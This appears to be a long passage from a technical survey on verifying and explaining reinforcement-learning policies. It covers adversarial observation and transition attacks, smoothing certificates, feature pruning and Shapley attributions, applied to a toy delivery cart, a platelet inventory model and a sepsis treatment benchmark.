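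A policy can be fragile even if it is not a neural network. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) computed an optimal policy without a network for a small grid with a target and several traps. An attacker able to shift the agent's observed position by one cell could repeatedly send it into a trap. The cart's policy is also a plain rule. Making a network respond more smoothly to its inputs therefore cannot remove every weakness.

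For environments too large to solve exactly, the 2021 paper trains a second neural network as the attacker, which is rewarded whenever the policy loses reward. The attacker treats the policy as part of the environment, so it doesn't need the policy's weights or gradients. On two simulated running robots, earlier attacks had reduced the reward to less than a tenth of its normal value, mostly by making the robots stop. The learned attacker made them run backwards and collect large negative rewards.

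Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks when describing this attacker, because training a network doesn't guarantee the best solution. A learned attack, like a gradient attack, gives only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. For example, anyone who had relied on the earlier attacks on the robots would have concluded that the worst outcome was a robot standing still.

### Changing the environment's probabilities instead

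Oakley, Oprea and Tripakis (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Verification and Attack Synthesis in Stochastic Systems*, study an attacker who changes the transition probabilities of the Markov chain, whereas false readings leave the environment unchanged. They call a chain robust if no permitted change lowers the probability of a desired property by more than δ. This resembles (ε, α)-robustness, except that it counts only decreases in the property's probability and ε limits the change in each transition probability.

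Suppose an attacker can change each of the cart's existing transition probabilities by up to 0.1, as long as they still add up to 1. The chance of reaching the second job with 2 units left rises from 0.7 to 0.8, and the chance of getting stranded on that job rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The total risk becomes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, even though the gauge is always right. If the attacker can also create new transitions, even a cart with a full tank can get stranded. Oakley and colleagues examine both kinds of attacker and argue that the second matters in practice, because models built from observation leave out events nobody has seen yet.

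In general, neither bound implies the other. An attacker who falsifies readings can only make the policy take one of its own actions, with the effects the MDP assigns to it. At 1 unit of fuel, a false reading replaces a safe stop at the pump with a 30% risk of getting stranded, which is a much larger change than 0.1. An attacker who alters the probabilities, however, can produce effects that no action has. An analyst who is unsure about both the sensor and the roads needs a model with both kinds of uncertainty.

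Oakley and colleagues also search for the worst attack, using PRISM and a numerical optimiser. In their tests on two communication protocols and a robot in a grid, deriving a formula for the probability worked well when the attacker could change only a few transitions. When the attacker could change more, recomputing the probability for each candidate attack was faster. The optimiser, sequential least squares, improves an attack step by step and can stop at one that is only locally optimal. They show that this risk can be avoided when the attack is constrained by limits on individual transition probabilities and the property is written in PCTL, because the problem then reduces to checking an interval Markov chain.

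### Certificates that don't need a model

Much recent work on guaranteed robustness uses policy smoothing, which needs neither an MDP nor a list of readings. The user adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation and runs the noisy policy many times. Because the policy already works with noise, a small additional change to its observations can only shift the distribution of outcomes by a limited amount. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, give the bound

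P′ ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P) − τ/σ).

P is a lower confidence limit on the probability that the noisy policy reaches a certain total reward without an attack, and P′ is the same probability under attack. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The attacker's budget τ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the observations over the episode.

If the only reward is for finishing the task, this becomes a bound on P(F done). Suppose a noisy policy finishes in 930 of 1,000 runs. The 95% confidence limit that Wang and colleagues use subtracts about 4.3 percentage points, which leaves 88.7%. It follows, with the same confidence, that the policy has at least a 58% probability of finishing against an attack with τ = σ.

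This budget is very different from the ε of the worst-case check, which lets an attacker change a reading by ε at every step, with no limit on the total. An attack that shifts one feature by one unit in each of 100 steps has a size of √100 = 10. With σ = 1, the guaranteed probability of finishing would then be practically zero. A larger σ would improve the bound, but the policy would have to act on much noisier observations. Smoothing is therefore better suited to small or rare attacks, while the worst-case MDP can handle a gauge that may be wrong at any time. But smoothing also works for images and real-valued observations, where it is impossible to list every possible reading.

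Wang and colleagues confirm that the certified reward falls quickly as the attacker's budget grows and is far below the same policy's reward without noise. Their training method, CAMP, adds a term that helps each decision withstand larger attacks. It achieved up to twice the certified reward of earlier methods.

Li and colleagues extend such certificates to users who want to avoid bad outcomes, not just achieve a good average. They replace the average reward with a measure that also subtracts a penalty for variation between runs. Training for this measure usually produced better certified bounds, especially against larger attacks. But beyond some point, more caution made the bounds worse because the policies became too conservative.

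A smoothing certificate also covers only the policy that acts on noisy observations. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) notes that its certificate does not cover the policy it deploys, which runs without the noise. An operator who wants the guarantee has to keep adding the noise during deployment and accept the lower performance.

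## Removing an input to see whether safety depends on it

An attack with a small ε can miss an input that the policy uses heavily. Another test removes the input completely and recomputes the safety probability. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Safety-Oriented Pruning and Interpretation of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, call their version of this test VERINTER, for "verify and interpret". It combines model checking with pruning, or setting some of a neural network's weights to zero, usually to make the network smaller.

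### Cutting an input out of the network

In the first layer of a policy network, neuron j multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

W_j1 · f₁ + … + W_jd · f_d + b_j.

Feature pruning sets W_ji to zero for every neuron j, without retraining the network, so feature fᵢ no longer reaches the later layers. The tool then rebuilds the induced chain with the pruned network and compares the property's probability with its original value.

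Gross and Spieker conclude that the feature matters for that property if the probability changes, and has no influence otherwise.

The feature fᵢ enters the network only through the products W_ji · fᵢ, so setting these weights to zero has the same effect as keeping them and feeding the network fᵢ = 0 in every state. Feature pruning is therefore a remapping of every value of the feature to 0, and the network's output is the same for a missing input as for a true reading of zero. If the software subtracts a feature's average before passing it to the network, zero stands for the average reading instead.

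The small network from the gradient attack makes the delivery cart drive when the fuel reading minus 1.5 is positive. With the fuel input pruned, this value is always −1.5, so the cart refuels forever, and P(F stranded) and P(F done) both fall to 0.

### The 2024 experiments

Gross and Spieker pruned one feature in each of five environments, with one trained policy per environment:

| Environment | Pruned feature | Property | Before | After |
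|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | passenger's x-coordinate | finishes two jobs | 1 | 1 |
| Freeway | one pixel | crosses the road | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Crazy Climber | one pixel | no fall | 0 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance | x-coordinate | no collision within 100 steps | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Stock market | selling price | no bankruptcy | 1 | 1 |

The only large effect is in collision avoidance, where the probability of a collision rises from 0.32 to 0.75. The Crazy Climber row is hard to interpret because its label describes a policy that always falls, which pruning could not make worse, but the text describes one that avoids falls.

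The taxi result does not show that the policy ignores the passenger's location. The network still receives the passenger's y-coordinate, which may be enough to find them. The property also has no time limit, so a taxi that takes a long detour still counts as a success if its fuel lasts. The stock market result is equally weak evidence of safety, since a one-unit error in the selling price could raise the probability of bankruptcy by 0.81 in the 2022 attack study.

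They also pruned connections regardless of feature. In the taxi's input layer, removing the smallest weights first preserved the original probabilities for longer than removing weights at random, as one would expect, because random pruning sometimes removes a large weight. When they pruned each layer separately, no layer was consistently more important than the others for finishing two jobs or for picking up the passenger and then visiting the gas station.

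When about 42% of the first layer was pruned, the probability of finishing two jobs rose slightly, and Gross and Spieker suggest that pruning could improve safety. But they report a probability of 1 for the unpruned taxi, which pruning cannot increase. Unless the experiment used a different policy, the rise was only a recovery from a drop at lower levels of pruning.

### What the platelet policy uses

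The platelet study *COOL-MC*, from March 2026, prunes the inputs of a single policy one at a time. The policy takes eight features as input: the day of the week, five counts of units in stock (one for each remaining shelf life from one to five days), the pending order, and whether the model is at its ordering step or its demand step. One unit stands for four real platelet pools, and the store holds 30 units. The blood bank hands out its oldest units first, and each order arrives the next morning as fresh stock. Average demand ranges from 1.75 units on Saturdays to 8 on Wednesdays.

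The trained network has three hidden layers of 256 neurons. Its chain for the stockout property has 5,209 states, compared with about 1.68 million in the full MDP. Gross reports the effects of pruning as percentage changes, which give roughly the following probabilities within 200 steps:

| Input set to zero | Stockout | Full store |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.9% | 1.05% |
| units with 5 days left | 33% | 1.0% |
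| units with 4 days left | 29% | 1.3% |
| units with 2 days left | slightly lower | 1.2% |
| units with 1 day left | slightly lower | 1.4% |
| pending order | 2.9% | 1.05% |

Setting the day of the week to zero also lowers the stockout probability slightly. The largest of these decreases is about 0.9 percentage points, a relative decrease of 30%.

Gross concludes that the policy relies heavily on the two freshest stock levels to prevent shortages, and he attributes the small decreases to "minor decision noise". For the old stock, a simpler explanation is that setting the input to zero makes the store look emptier than it is, so the policy orders more. The store then runs empty less often and fills up more often, as the table shows. Monday is day 0 in the model, so pruning the day input makes every day look like a Monday. Monday's average demand of 6.5 units is above the weekly average of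 5.1, which may also lead the policy to order more.

By the same reasoning, hiding the fresh stock should also lead to larger orders and fewer stockouts, but the stockout probability rises more than tenfold. The network may have learned to order less when its input shows no fresh stock, or it may be ordering more than the store can hold. The model does not allow such oversized orders, and the study gives no rule for what happens when the pruned policy tries to place one. If the tool replaced them with no order at all, the blood bank would run out because the policy's orders were too large. Listing the orders that the pruned policy chooses would show which explanation is right.

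Removing the pending order changes neither probability. This probably follows from the model itself, though Gross suggests that the policy has learned to get the information it needs from the stock levels. When the policy chooses an order, yesterday's order has already arrived as fresh stock, and today's does not exist yet. If the model resets the pending order after each delivery, the feature is 0 at every decision, so replacing it with 0 changes nothing for any network. If the model does not reset it, the feature exactly copies the freshest stock level.

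### Replacing one order size with another

The same study also changes the policy's output by replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6, then rebuilds the chain. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8% of the reachable states, yet the stockout probability falls only slightly, from 0.029 to 0.0287, and the probability of a full store from 0.0105 to 0.0103. Gross infers that the policy places these orders when there is already enough stock to absorb a smaller delivery.

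This explanation is plausible, but there are at least two others. The 11.8% is a share of states, not of visits, and the blood bank may rarely enter these states. The policy can also correct a small order the next day by ordering more once it observes the lower stock. Replacing the order on a single day and following the consequences would test this last explanation.

Replacing actions usefully complements pruning inputs, because an input can affect safety only through the actions it changes. If a feature only determined whether the policy ordered 14 or 6 units, pruning it would hardly change the stockout probability, even though the policy used it constantly.

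### What a changed probability shows

If the policy's choices did not depend on an input, pruning that input would leave every action, and therefore the whole chain, unchanged. So a changed probability proves only that the policy acts differently in at least one reachable state when it reads 0 instead of the true value. The size and even the direction of the change in probability depend on the replacement value.

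For the cart, pruning the fuel input lowers the risk by 0.07. Replacing the fuel reading with a constant 2 or 3 would raise the risk by 0.16, because the cart would drive every time.

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that any baseline value is ambiguous because it could be either a real input or a placeholder for a missing one. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek make a similar objection for reinforcement learning in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025). Unless the training included missing inputs, the policy will not have learned to treat a special value as a sign that the input is missing.

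The choice of units can also reverse the result. Suppose the cart's gauge displayed the fuel used since the last refill, u = 3 − fuel, and the network drove when 1.5 − u was positive. This network would act as the original does in every state. But pruning its input leaves +1.5, so the cart always drives and its risk rises to 0.23. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows the same effect with two equivalent linear models, which get different importance scores because a baseline of zero means something different in each.

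A policy can also rely on an input that another policy could do without. For example, a cart with no fuel gauge could drive to its first job and then, at every later decision, drive with probability 0.3 and refuel otherwise. Its risk would be 0.3 × 0.23 = 0.069, slightly lower than the original cart's, although it would refuel 2.3 times on average before the second job. To learn whether a vehicle needs the sensor, an analyst has to find or train a policy that works without it, because pruning tests only the trained network.

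### Inputs that duplicate each other

Suppose the cart has two fuel gauges that always agree. One network drives if the higher reading is at least 2, and another drives if the lower reading is at least 2. With both gauges working, the two networks behave identically. Pruning separates them, as P(F done) shows:

| Rule for driving | Both gauges | One pruned | Both pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| higher reading at least 2 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
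| lower reading at least 2 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

In the first network, each gauge looks unimportant when pruned alone because the network can still use the other one. An engineer who tested each gauge separately and then removed both would be left with a cart that never delivers anything. The engineer can easily avoid this error by keeping each removed input pruned while testing the next one. The second gauge tested then turns out to be essential, so the order of testing determines which gauge is kept.

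This problem is well known in statistics. In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) study leave-one-out importance, the accuracy lost by predicting without one feature. If another feature is an exact copy, the feature's importance by this measure is zero, however strongly the outcome depends on the information the two share. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this value technically correct but easy to misread.

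The platelet policy may have a similar problem, since its inputs are related. Yesterday's order determines today's freshest stock, and no orders arrive on Sundays or Mondays, so the freshest stock level is always zero on those days. This input therefore contains some information about the day of the week. Pruning only the weekday input does not measure how much the policy would lose without any information about the day.

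### Using many values instead of one

Since the result depends on the replacement, an analyst can try many replacement values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) lists several distributions from which existing methods draw these values, and two are easy to apply to the cart. The first gives every fuel level the same probability. The second uses each level as often as the unmodified policy encounters it. Under that policy, the cart makes an average of 2.3 decisions per run: 1.3 with a full tank, 0.7 with 2 units, 0.2 with 1 unit and 0.1 with an empty tank. When its fuel reading is drawn at random from these, the cart drives with probability 2/2.3, or about 0.87.

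Another option is to draw only from states in which all other features have their current values. Before the first job, the tank is always full, so the cart drives. Before the second job, the policy makes 1.3 decisions on average, 1.0 of which are to drive, so a random draw leads to driving with probability 0.77.

| Replacement for the fuel reading | P(F stranded) | P(F done) |
|---|---|---|
| none (true reading) | 0.07 | 0.93 |
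| always 0, as in pruning | 0 | 0 |
| always 2 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| random, all levels equally likely | 0.115 | 0.885 |
| random, from all decisions | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| random, from decisions with the same job count | 0.177 | 0.823 |
| any reading at any time | 0 to 0.23 | 0 to 1 |

In the random rows, the cart draws a new reading at every step. If it instead drew one reading from all decisions and kept it for the whole run, its risk would still be 0.20, but P(F done) would fall to 0.67 because 13% of carts would refuel forever.

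Averaging over random readings is less arbitrary than using a single constant, but it can still hide the policy's reliance on an input. If the random readings lead to driving with probability p, the risk is 0.23p. For p ≈ 0.30, this equals the original risk of 0.07, so the fuel gauge would score zero even though the cart's actions no longer depended on its fuel.

The two ways of drawing from past decisions also measure different things. Drawing from all decisions can produce impossible combinations, such as 2 units of fuel before the first job. Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to an impossible state has no clear interpretation, so they draw only from decisions where the other features had the same values. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) notes that this conditional method requires more complex and error-prone estimates. That is less of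 a problem here, because we can compute how often the policy visits each state from the induced chain.

However, conditional draws can also hide a dangerous dependence. In the cart with two identical gauges, the missing reading always equals the remaining one. The conditional method therefore fills in the correct value and shows no effect, even for the network that stops delivering when one gauge reads 0. The method measures the information lost when an input is removed. To find out what happens when a cable breaks, an engineer should use the value that the broken gauge actually sends.

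The last row of the table is the worst-case check with ε as large as the feature's whole range. It is the only method in the table that can prove an input does not matter for a property, as it does for the cart's job count. A wide interval is less informative because it may come from a sequence of readings that no real fault would produce.

Trying each constant separately is also worthwhile when a feature has few values. The freshest platelet stock ranges from 0 to 30 units, so this takes 31 chains. If a typical constant such as 6 caused few stockouts, the jump to 33% would mostly be due to how the policy reacts to an input of zero. If every constant caused many stockouts, that would be much stronger evidence that the policy needs to follow the fresh stock.

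### Removing groups and sharing the credit

The most direct way to deal with duplicate inputs is to prune them together. For the cart with two gauges, pruning both gives the correct answer in one step. The analyst has to choose the groups, though, and testing every combination soon takes too long. The platelet policy's eight features form 28 pairs, while the sepsis policy's 47 features form 1,081 pairs and 16,215 triples. Grouping inputs by what they measure, such as all fuel sensors or all stock levels, is a reasonable start.

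Shapley values take every combination into account. They come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Let v(C) be the result when the policy has only the features in the set C. With n features in total, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ over sets C without i of |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

This is the average change from adding feature i, taken over all possible orders of adding the features. The values of all features sum to the difference between the result with every feature and the result with none.

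*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) applies this formula to a policy's performance. It fills in missing features with the conditional method and defines v(C) as the expected total reward. A safety probability also fits this definition. If the only reward is 1, given when the cart gets stranded, and there is no discount, the expected total reward is P(F stranded).

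For the original cart, v is 0.20 with no features, 0.177 with only the job count, and 0.07 with the fuel level, whether or not the job count is included. The fuel level therefore gets a Shapley value of −0.118, and the job count gets −0.012. These sum to the change in risk from 0.20 to 0.07.

But the cart's network doesn't use the job count, which gets credit only because knowing that no job is finished reveals that the tank is full. If the missing fuel reading is drawn from all decisions instead, the job count gets 0 and the fuel level gets the full −0.13. Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional method but leave the choice between the two methods to the user. In one of their examples, a car observes road signs that show a direction and a distance. Either one identifies the junction, so both get equal credit for the car's turn.

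In a small grid world from a 2023 paper, knowing the x-coordinate was worth 1.43 points of reward on average and knowing the y-coordinate was worth 0.64. In one cell, however, the y-coordinate had a negative value, because an agent that knew only this coordinate was more likely to choose the wrong direction. In a taxi environment, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger also had a negative value, because without the passenger's location the taxi tended to drive towards the destination too early.

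These explanations involve policies that nobody would deploy, such as a taxi policy that receives the destination but not the passenger's pickup location. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why the behaviour of such reduced models should affect a feature's importance. They also show that Shapley values do not solve the problem of duplicate features. If an important feature has many exact copies, each receives only a small share of the credit, so all may look unimportant.

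Shapley values also fail to distinguish the two networks in the two-gauge cart example. Let v(C) be P(F done) with the gauges outside C pruned. Each gauge then has a Shapley value of 0.465, half of 0.93, in both networks, even though one network still works after losing a gauge and the other fails completely. The loss from removing one gauge and the gain from having that gauge alone instead of none are simpler measures that do distinguish them. For the network that uses the higher reading, the loss is 0 and the gain is 0.93. For the network that uses the lower reading, the loss is 0.93 and the gain is 0. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines similar measures for predictions, called conditional and marginal importance, and warns that marginal importance can be large for a feature that is merely correlated with the real cause.

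Computing exact Shapley values requires a result for each of the 2ⁿ subsets of n features. The platelet policy requires 256 chains, which is probably manageable, and the taxi policy requires 1,024, but the sepsis policy requires about 1.4 × 10¹⁴. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train neural networks to estimate the values instead. This makes larger problems feasible, but the estimates are less precise than a model checker's results.

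*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) replaces the average in the Shapley formula with a minimum, so that a feature counts as important only if it adds something to every set of other features. The paper's example is a chain of three variables, each equal to the one before it plus noise. Only the last is needed to predict the outcome, but the Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The minimum gives 0, 0 and 1, which correctly marks the first two as redundant.

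The method assumes that if a feature adds nothing to one set, it adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti prove this for prediction problems under standard assumptions, but it can fail when missing inputs are set to zero. In the network that uses the lower reading, the first gauge adds nothing on its own, because the missing second gauge reads 0 and the cart keeps refuelling. When the second gauge is present, adding the first raises P(F done) from 0 to 0.93. Each gauge's minimum contribution is 0, so the method would classify both as redundant, although losing either one stops all deliveries.

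## Finding the states in which an input matters

Pruning an input gives one number for the whole policy, so it doesn't show in which states the policy uses the input. The number also depends on the value that replaces the missing reading. A finer method scores every input in each state the policy can reach and labels the state with the results. The model checker can then compute, for example, the probability of reaching a dangerous state in which the policy ignores its fuel gauge.

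### Scoring an input in a single state

Permutation importance measures how often the policy's action changes when one feature takes its value from other observations. Leo Breiman introduced the idea in 2001 for random forests, and Gross applies it to single states in the sepsis study. Let o₁, …, o_N be the observations in the N states of the policy's induced chain, and let o[i ← v] be the observation o with feature i set to v. The importance of feature i at observation o is

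Iᵢ(o) = (number of k for which π(o[i ← value of feature i in oₖ]) ≠ π(o)) / N.

Gross describes the procedure as randomly shuffling one feature's values across the observations. A single shuffle gives each state only one new value, so its score is either 0 or 1. The average over many shuffles approaches Iᵢ, because every value is equally likely to end up in every state. For the sepsis model, with 717 states and 47 features, shuffling each feature once takes about 34,000 policy queries, and trying every value takes about 24 million.

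The delivery cart makes decisions in five states, with fuel levels of 3, 2, 1, 0 and 3. The last column of the table shows how its risk of being stranded changes if it takes the other action once and then follows its normal policy.

| True state (fuel, jobs finished) | Normal action | Replacement readings that change the action | Importance of fuel | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | drive | 1, 0 | 2/5 | 0 |
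| (2, 1) | drive | 1, 0 | 2/5 | −0.1 |
| (1, 1) | refuel | 3, 2, 3 | 3/5 | +0.3 |
| (0, 1) | refuel | 3, 2, 3 | 3/5 | +1 |
| (3, 1) | drive | 1, 0 | 2/5 | 0 |

Permutation importance correctly gives the job count a score of 0 in every state. But it gives the fuel reading the same score in (3, 1), where the cart can no longer be stranded whatever it does, as in (2, 1), where all of the policy's risk arises. The scores are the same because permutation importance counts only changed actions, and a changed action does not always change safety.

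The scores also depend on the set of replacement values. The two refuelling states score higher because three of the five readings are high. If each reading were weighted by how often the cart encounters it, the score with 2 units left would fall from 0.4 to 0.13, and the score with 1 unit left would rise from 0.6 to 0.87. Both weightings are reasonable, but an analyst should say which one they used.

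### Turning the scores into labels and queries

For the step from scores to queries, Gross cites Gross and Spieker (2025), in *PCTL Model Checking for Temporal RL Policy Safety Explanations*. The procedure is short:

1. Build the induced chain and store the observation in each state.
2. Score every feature in every state.
3. Attach the name of the highest-scoring feature to the state as a label, such as `imp_fuel`. If all features score 0, use a separate label, because any "most important" feature would then be arbitrary.
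4. Pass the labelled chain to Storm and query the labels like any others.

The obvious query, `P=? [ F "imp_fuel" ]`, returns 1 for the cart. This tells us very little, because the initial state already has the label and every run therefore satisfies the property at once. It is more useful to combine importance with danger. Let `ignores_fuel` mark the states in which no replacement reading changes the action, and let `low` mark those with 0 or 1 unit left before the second job. Two queries then show whether the cart gets into trouble while it ignores its gauge:

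```
P=? [ F ("low" & "ignores_fuel") ]
P=? [ "ignores_fuel" U "stranded" ]
```

For the original policy, both probabilities are 0, although its risk is 0.07. For a cart that always drives, the first is 0.3 and the second is 0.23, its entire risk. The always-driving cart gets stranded because it never uses the gauge, while the original cart uses the gauge correctly and then takes a gamble with 2 units. A better sensor would help neither cart, but the second query shows which policy does not respond to low fuel.

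Duplicate inputs can be falsely labeled "ignored". In the two-gauge cart that uses the higher reading, both gauges would get this label at 2 units. Replacing both readings at once avoids the error.

### The sepsis study

The largest published application of these labels is the sepsis study by Gross from February 2026. Its model comes from *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024), which used American intensive-care records to build a benchmark for learning algorithms. *ICU-Sepsis* divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and groups similar conditions into clusters. Each cluster is one state, and its 47 features are the average values of the patients in it. Three more states, for survival, death and the end of a run, bring the total to 716. Gross added a start state that sends patients to the clusters in the proportions seen at admission.

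An action combines one of five doses of intravenous fluid with one of five doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The benchmark treats an action as admissible in a state only if doctors chose it there more than 20 times. Any other action has the same effect as picking an admissible one at random. The model therefore contains only treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and even a policy that acts at random achieves a survival probability of 0.78, the same as the doctors' estimated policy.

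Gross first computed what any treatment policy could achieve. The labels for these queries come from the 47 features. "Severe organ failure" means a SOFA score (a standard measure of organ failure) in the top quarter, "low blood pressure" means blood pressure in the bottom quarter, and "high lactate", a sign of metabolic distress, means lactate in the top quarter.

| Event | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
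| Survival | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| Survival without ever having severe organ failure | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| Severe organ failure together with high lactate | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| Severe organ failure | 0.4428 | not reported |
| Low blood pressure | 0.5274 | not reported |
| Severe organ failure together with low blood pressure | 0.1865 | not reported |
| Death without ever having severe organ failure | 0.0504 | not reported |
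| Death without ever having low blood pressure | 0.0532 | not reported |

Gross calls events with a high minimum probability unavoidable. This is correct for the model, but the minimum includes patients who already have the condition when they arrive, when no treatment can prevent it. Starting the query only from patients who arrive without the condition would show how often it develops in hospital despite the best treatment.

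The policy network has four layers of 512 neurons. It first learned to copy an optimal policy that Storm had computed, and then trained for another 25,000 episodes. During these episodes, a shield replaced every suboptimal action with a randomly chosen optimal one. The trained policy reaches the maximum survival probability.

Labelling each state with the policy's action shows which treatments it chooses. The policy gives neither drug in 32.4% of states, the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors in 20.4%, and the maximum dose of both in 2.8%. About 21.6% of patients survive without ever receiving treatment. At some point, 54.1% of patients receive the maximum fluid dose without vasopressors, and 10.3% receive the maximum dose of both.

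The most important input was `input_4hourly`, the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. Removing it from the network reduced survival more than removing any other input, and it had the highest permutation importance in 93.4% of states. The probability of reaching a state where it ranks first is 1.0. Gross concludes that the policy relies mainly on past doses "rather than the patient's evolving condition", and that it may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose.

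The probability of 1.0 adds almost no information to the 93.4%. Under an optimal policy, a run lasts 11 steps on average, so a patient would almost certainly reach at least one state with such a common label. If the tool also gave the label to the artificial start state, the result would be exactly 1 whatever happened afterwards. The expected share of treatment decisions with the label would be more informative, because it accounts for how often patients visit each state.

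### Does the policy follow past doses instead of the patient?

A rank doesn't show how much more important the first feature is than the second. For example, the fluid dose would rank first in a state if replacing it changed the action for 60% of values and replacing blood pressure changed it for 59%, though the policy could depend heavily on both. Publishing the scores for all 47 features would show how far apart they are.

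The scale of the inputs could also favour the fluid dose. Fluid volumes in millilitres run into the hundreds or thousands, while blood pH varies by a few tenths, and the output of a network trained on raw values tends to depend most on the large ones. Choudhary and colleagues supply the cluster averages in normalised form, which would remove most of this problem, but Gross doesn't state which form the network received. Retraining on inputs scaled to equal spread, with several random seeds, would show whether the same feature still dominates.

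The last dose is also correlated with how ill the patient was because, as Choudhary and colleagues note, doctors adjust doses as the patient's condition changes. The model's construction strengthens this correlation because the fluid dose helps define the clusters. A cluster with a high recorded dose probably contains mostly patients whose doctors kept giving a lot of fluid, and the admissible actions are the ones those doctors chose often. If the benchmark took the feature and the recorded treatment from the same four-hour block, the feature would even reveal the doctors' choice directly. An optimal policy for this model could therefore have good reason to use the fluid dose.

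Gross doesn't report these correlations, but anyone can calculate them from the averages the benchmark publishes for every cluster. If the correlations are strong, swapping the fluid dose alone creates unrealistic patients, such as one in deep shock who has received no fluid. Taking replacement values only from clusters of patients in a similar condition would be a fairer test.

Some changed actions also have no effect in this model. If a state has only one admissible treatment, all 25 actions do the same thing, so no input can matter for survival there, however often the action changes. A switch between neighbouring fluid doses counts as much as a switch from no treatment to the maximum dose of both drugs.

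The most basic difficulty is that the policy is already optimal. With true readings, it can reach every state and chooses a best action in each, up to rounding. No patient in the model would be better off under another policy, whatever this one bases its decisions on. "Weakness" can therefore refer only to what happens when something changes.

If a nurse enters the last fluid dose incorrectly, the policy may choose a worse treatment, and the remapping and worst-case methods can measure the loss. The policy may also choose worse treatments in a hospital where doses and symptoms are related differently. Gross raises this concern about generalisation, and it seems reasonable, but testing it requires a second model, for example one built from another hospital's records.

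The network may also have learned to identify each cluster by its exact fluid value. The values are averages over many patients, so almost every cluster probably has a unique value, and a network this large could memorise the best action for each. Such a policy would fail on real patients, whose values lie between the averages. Rounding the fluid input to the five dose levels and recomputing survival would test this. A sharp fall in survival would suggest that the policy uses details of the number that have no medical meaning.

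Even the optimum depends on how the benchmark was made. When Choudhary and colleagues included actions that doctors had chosen only slightly more than 5 times, the best achievable survival rose to 0.96, compared with 0.77 in the patient records. They suspect that the policy exploited rare treatments that had worked by chance. The stricter threshold lowers the maximum to 0.88, but may not exclude all such treatments. They also warn against using the benchmark to guide medical practice, as does Gross.

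### Correlated neurons in safety-labelled states

Researchers can also use state labels to study the inside of the network. In *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Gross and Spieker (2025) run the policy on all states that belong to a verified property and record how strongly each neuron responds. They then build a graph in which every neuron, including the inputs, is a node, and the weight of each connection is the correlation between two neurons' responses. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, gives a high score to neurons that correlate with many other high-scoring neurons. A second algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely correlated neurons.

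Gross and Spieker compared two properties of one taxi policy, finishing one job and finishing two. The policy does each with a probability of 1, but the first property covers 12 states and the second 206. For one job, the most important inputs were the fuel level, the x-coordinate of the destination and the number of finished jobs. Pruning these together reduced the probability of finishing a job to 0. For two jobs, the most important inputs were the destination and the number of finished jobs, and pruning them reduced the probability to 0.25. They explain that there are four possible destinations and the taxi now finds the right one only by chance.

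The communities for the two properties overlapped by about 97%, so the network seems to use largely the same parts for both. In a cleaning-robot environment, two properties about energy and wrong room changes gave the same ranking of inputs, and their communities overlapped by 95%.

A second comparison split the 206 states by how much the decision seemed to matter. The 22 states in which the network's highest and lowest action values differed by at least 100 counted as critical. The destination ranked high in both groups. Whether a passenger was on board was among the top three inputs only in the critical states, and the taxi's x-coordinate was among them only in the other states. The communities overlapped by about 93%.

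These rankings are weaker evidence of reliance than a changed action, because correlation doesn't show that one neuron affects another. Suppose the cart had a second, identical fuel gauge whose connections to the network all had a weight of zero. Its reading could not affect the policy's actions, but it would correlate with every neuron exactly as the first gauge's does, so both would get the same score.

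The result for the first job shows a related problem. The first passenger always has the same destination, so its correlation with any other variable is undefined. The destination can appear important in the graph only if the 12 states include some from just after the delivery, when the job count has gone up and a new passenger has appeared. The ranking would then reflect what changes at the end of the job rather than what the taxi needs to finish it.

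The pruning results confirm that the selected inputs matter as a group. But removing two or three inputs at once could easily break any taxi policy, and Gross and Spieker don't report a comparison with pruning the lowest-ranked inputs.

### Ranking states by how much a decision affects safety

The gap between a network's action values is a poor guide to danger if the network is wrong about the consequences. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, calculate the importance of a decision from the MDP instead. Let e(s, a) be the highest probability of staying safe after taking action a in state s, assuming the best possible decisions from then on. The rank of the state is

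rank(s) = maxₐ e(s, a) − minₐ e(s, a).

For the cart, staying safe means never being stranded. In the small network used for the gradient attack, the values of driving and refuelling differ by the fuel reading minus 1.5. The two measures give very different results:

| True state | Gap between the network's values | Rank from the MDP |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 1.5 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
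| (0, 1) | 1.5 | 1 |
| (3, 1) | 1.5 | 0 |

A full tank is as critical as an empty one according to the network's values. In the MDP, however, a single bad decision is harmless with a full tank but certain to strand the cart with an empty one.

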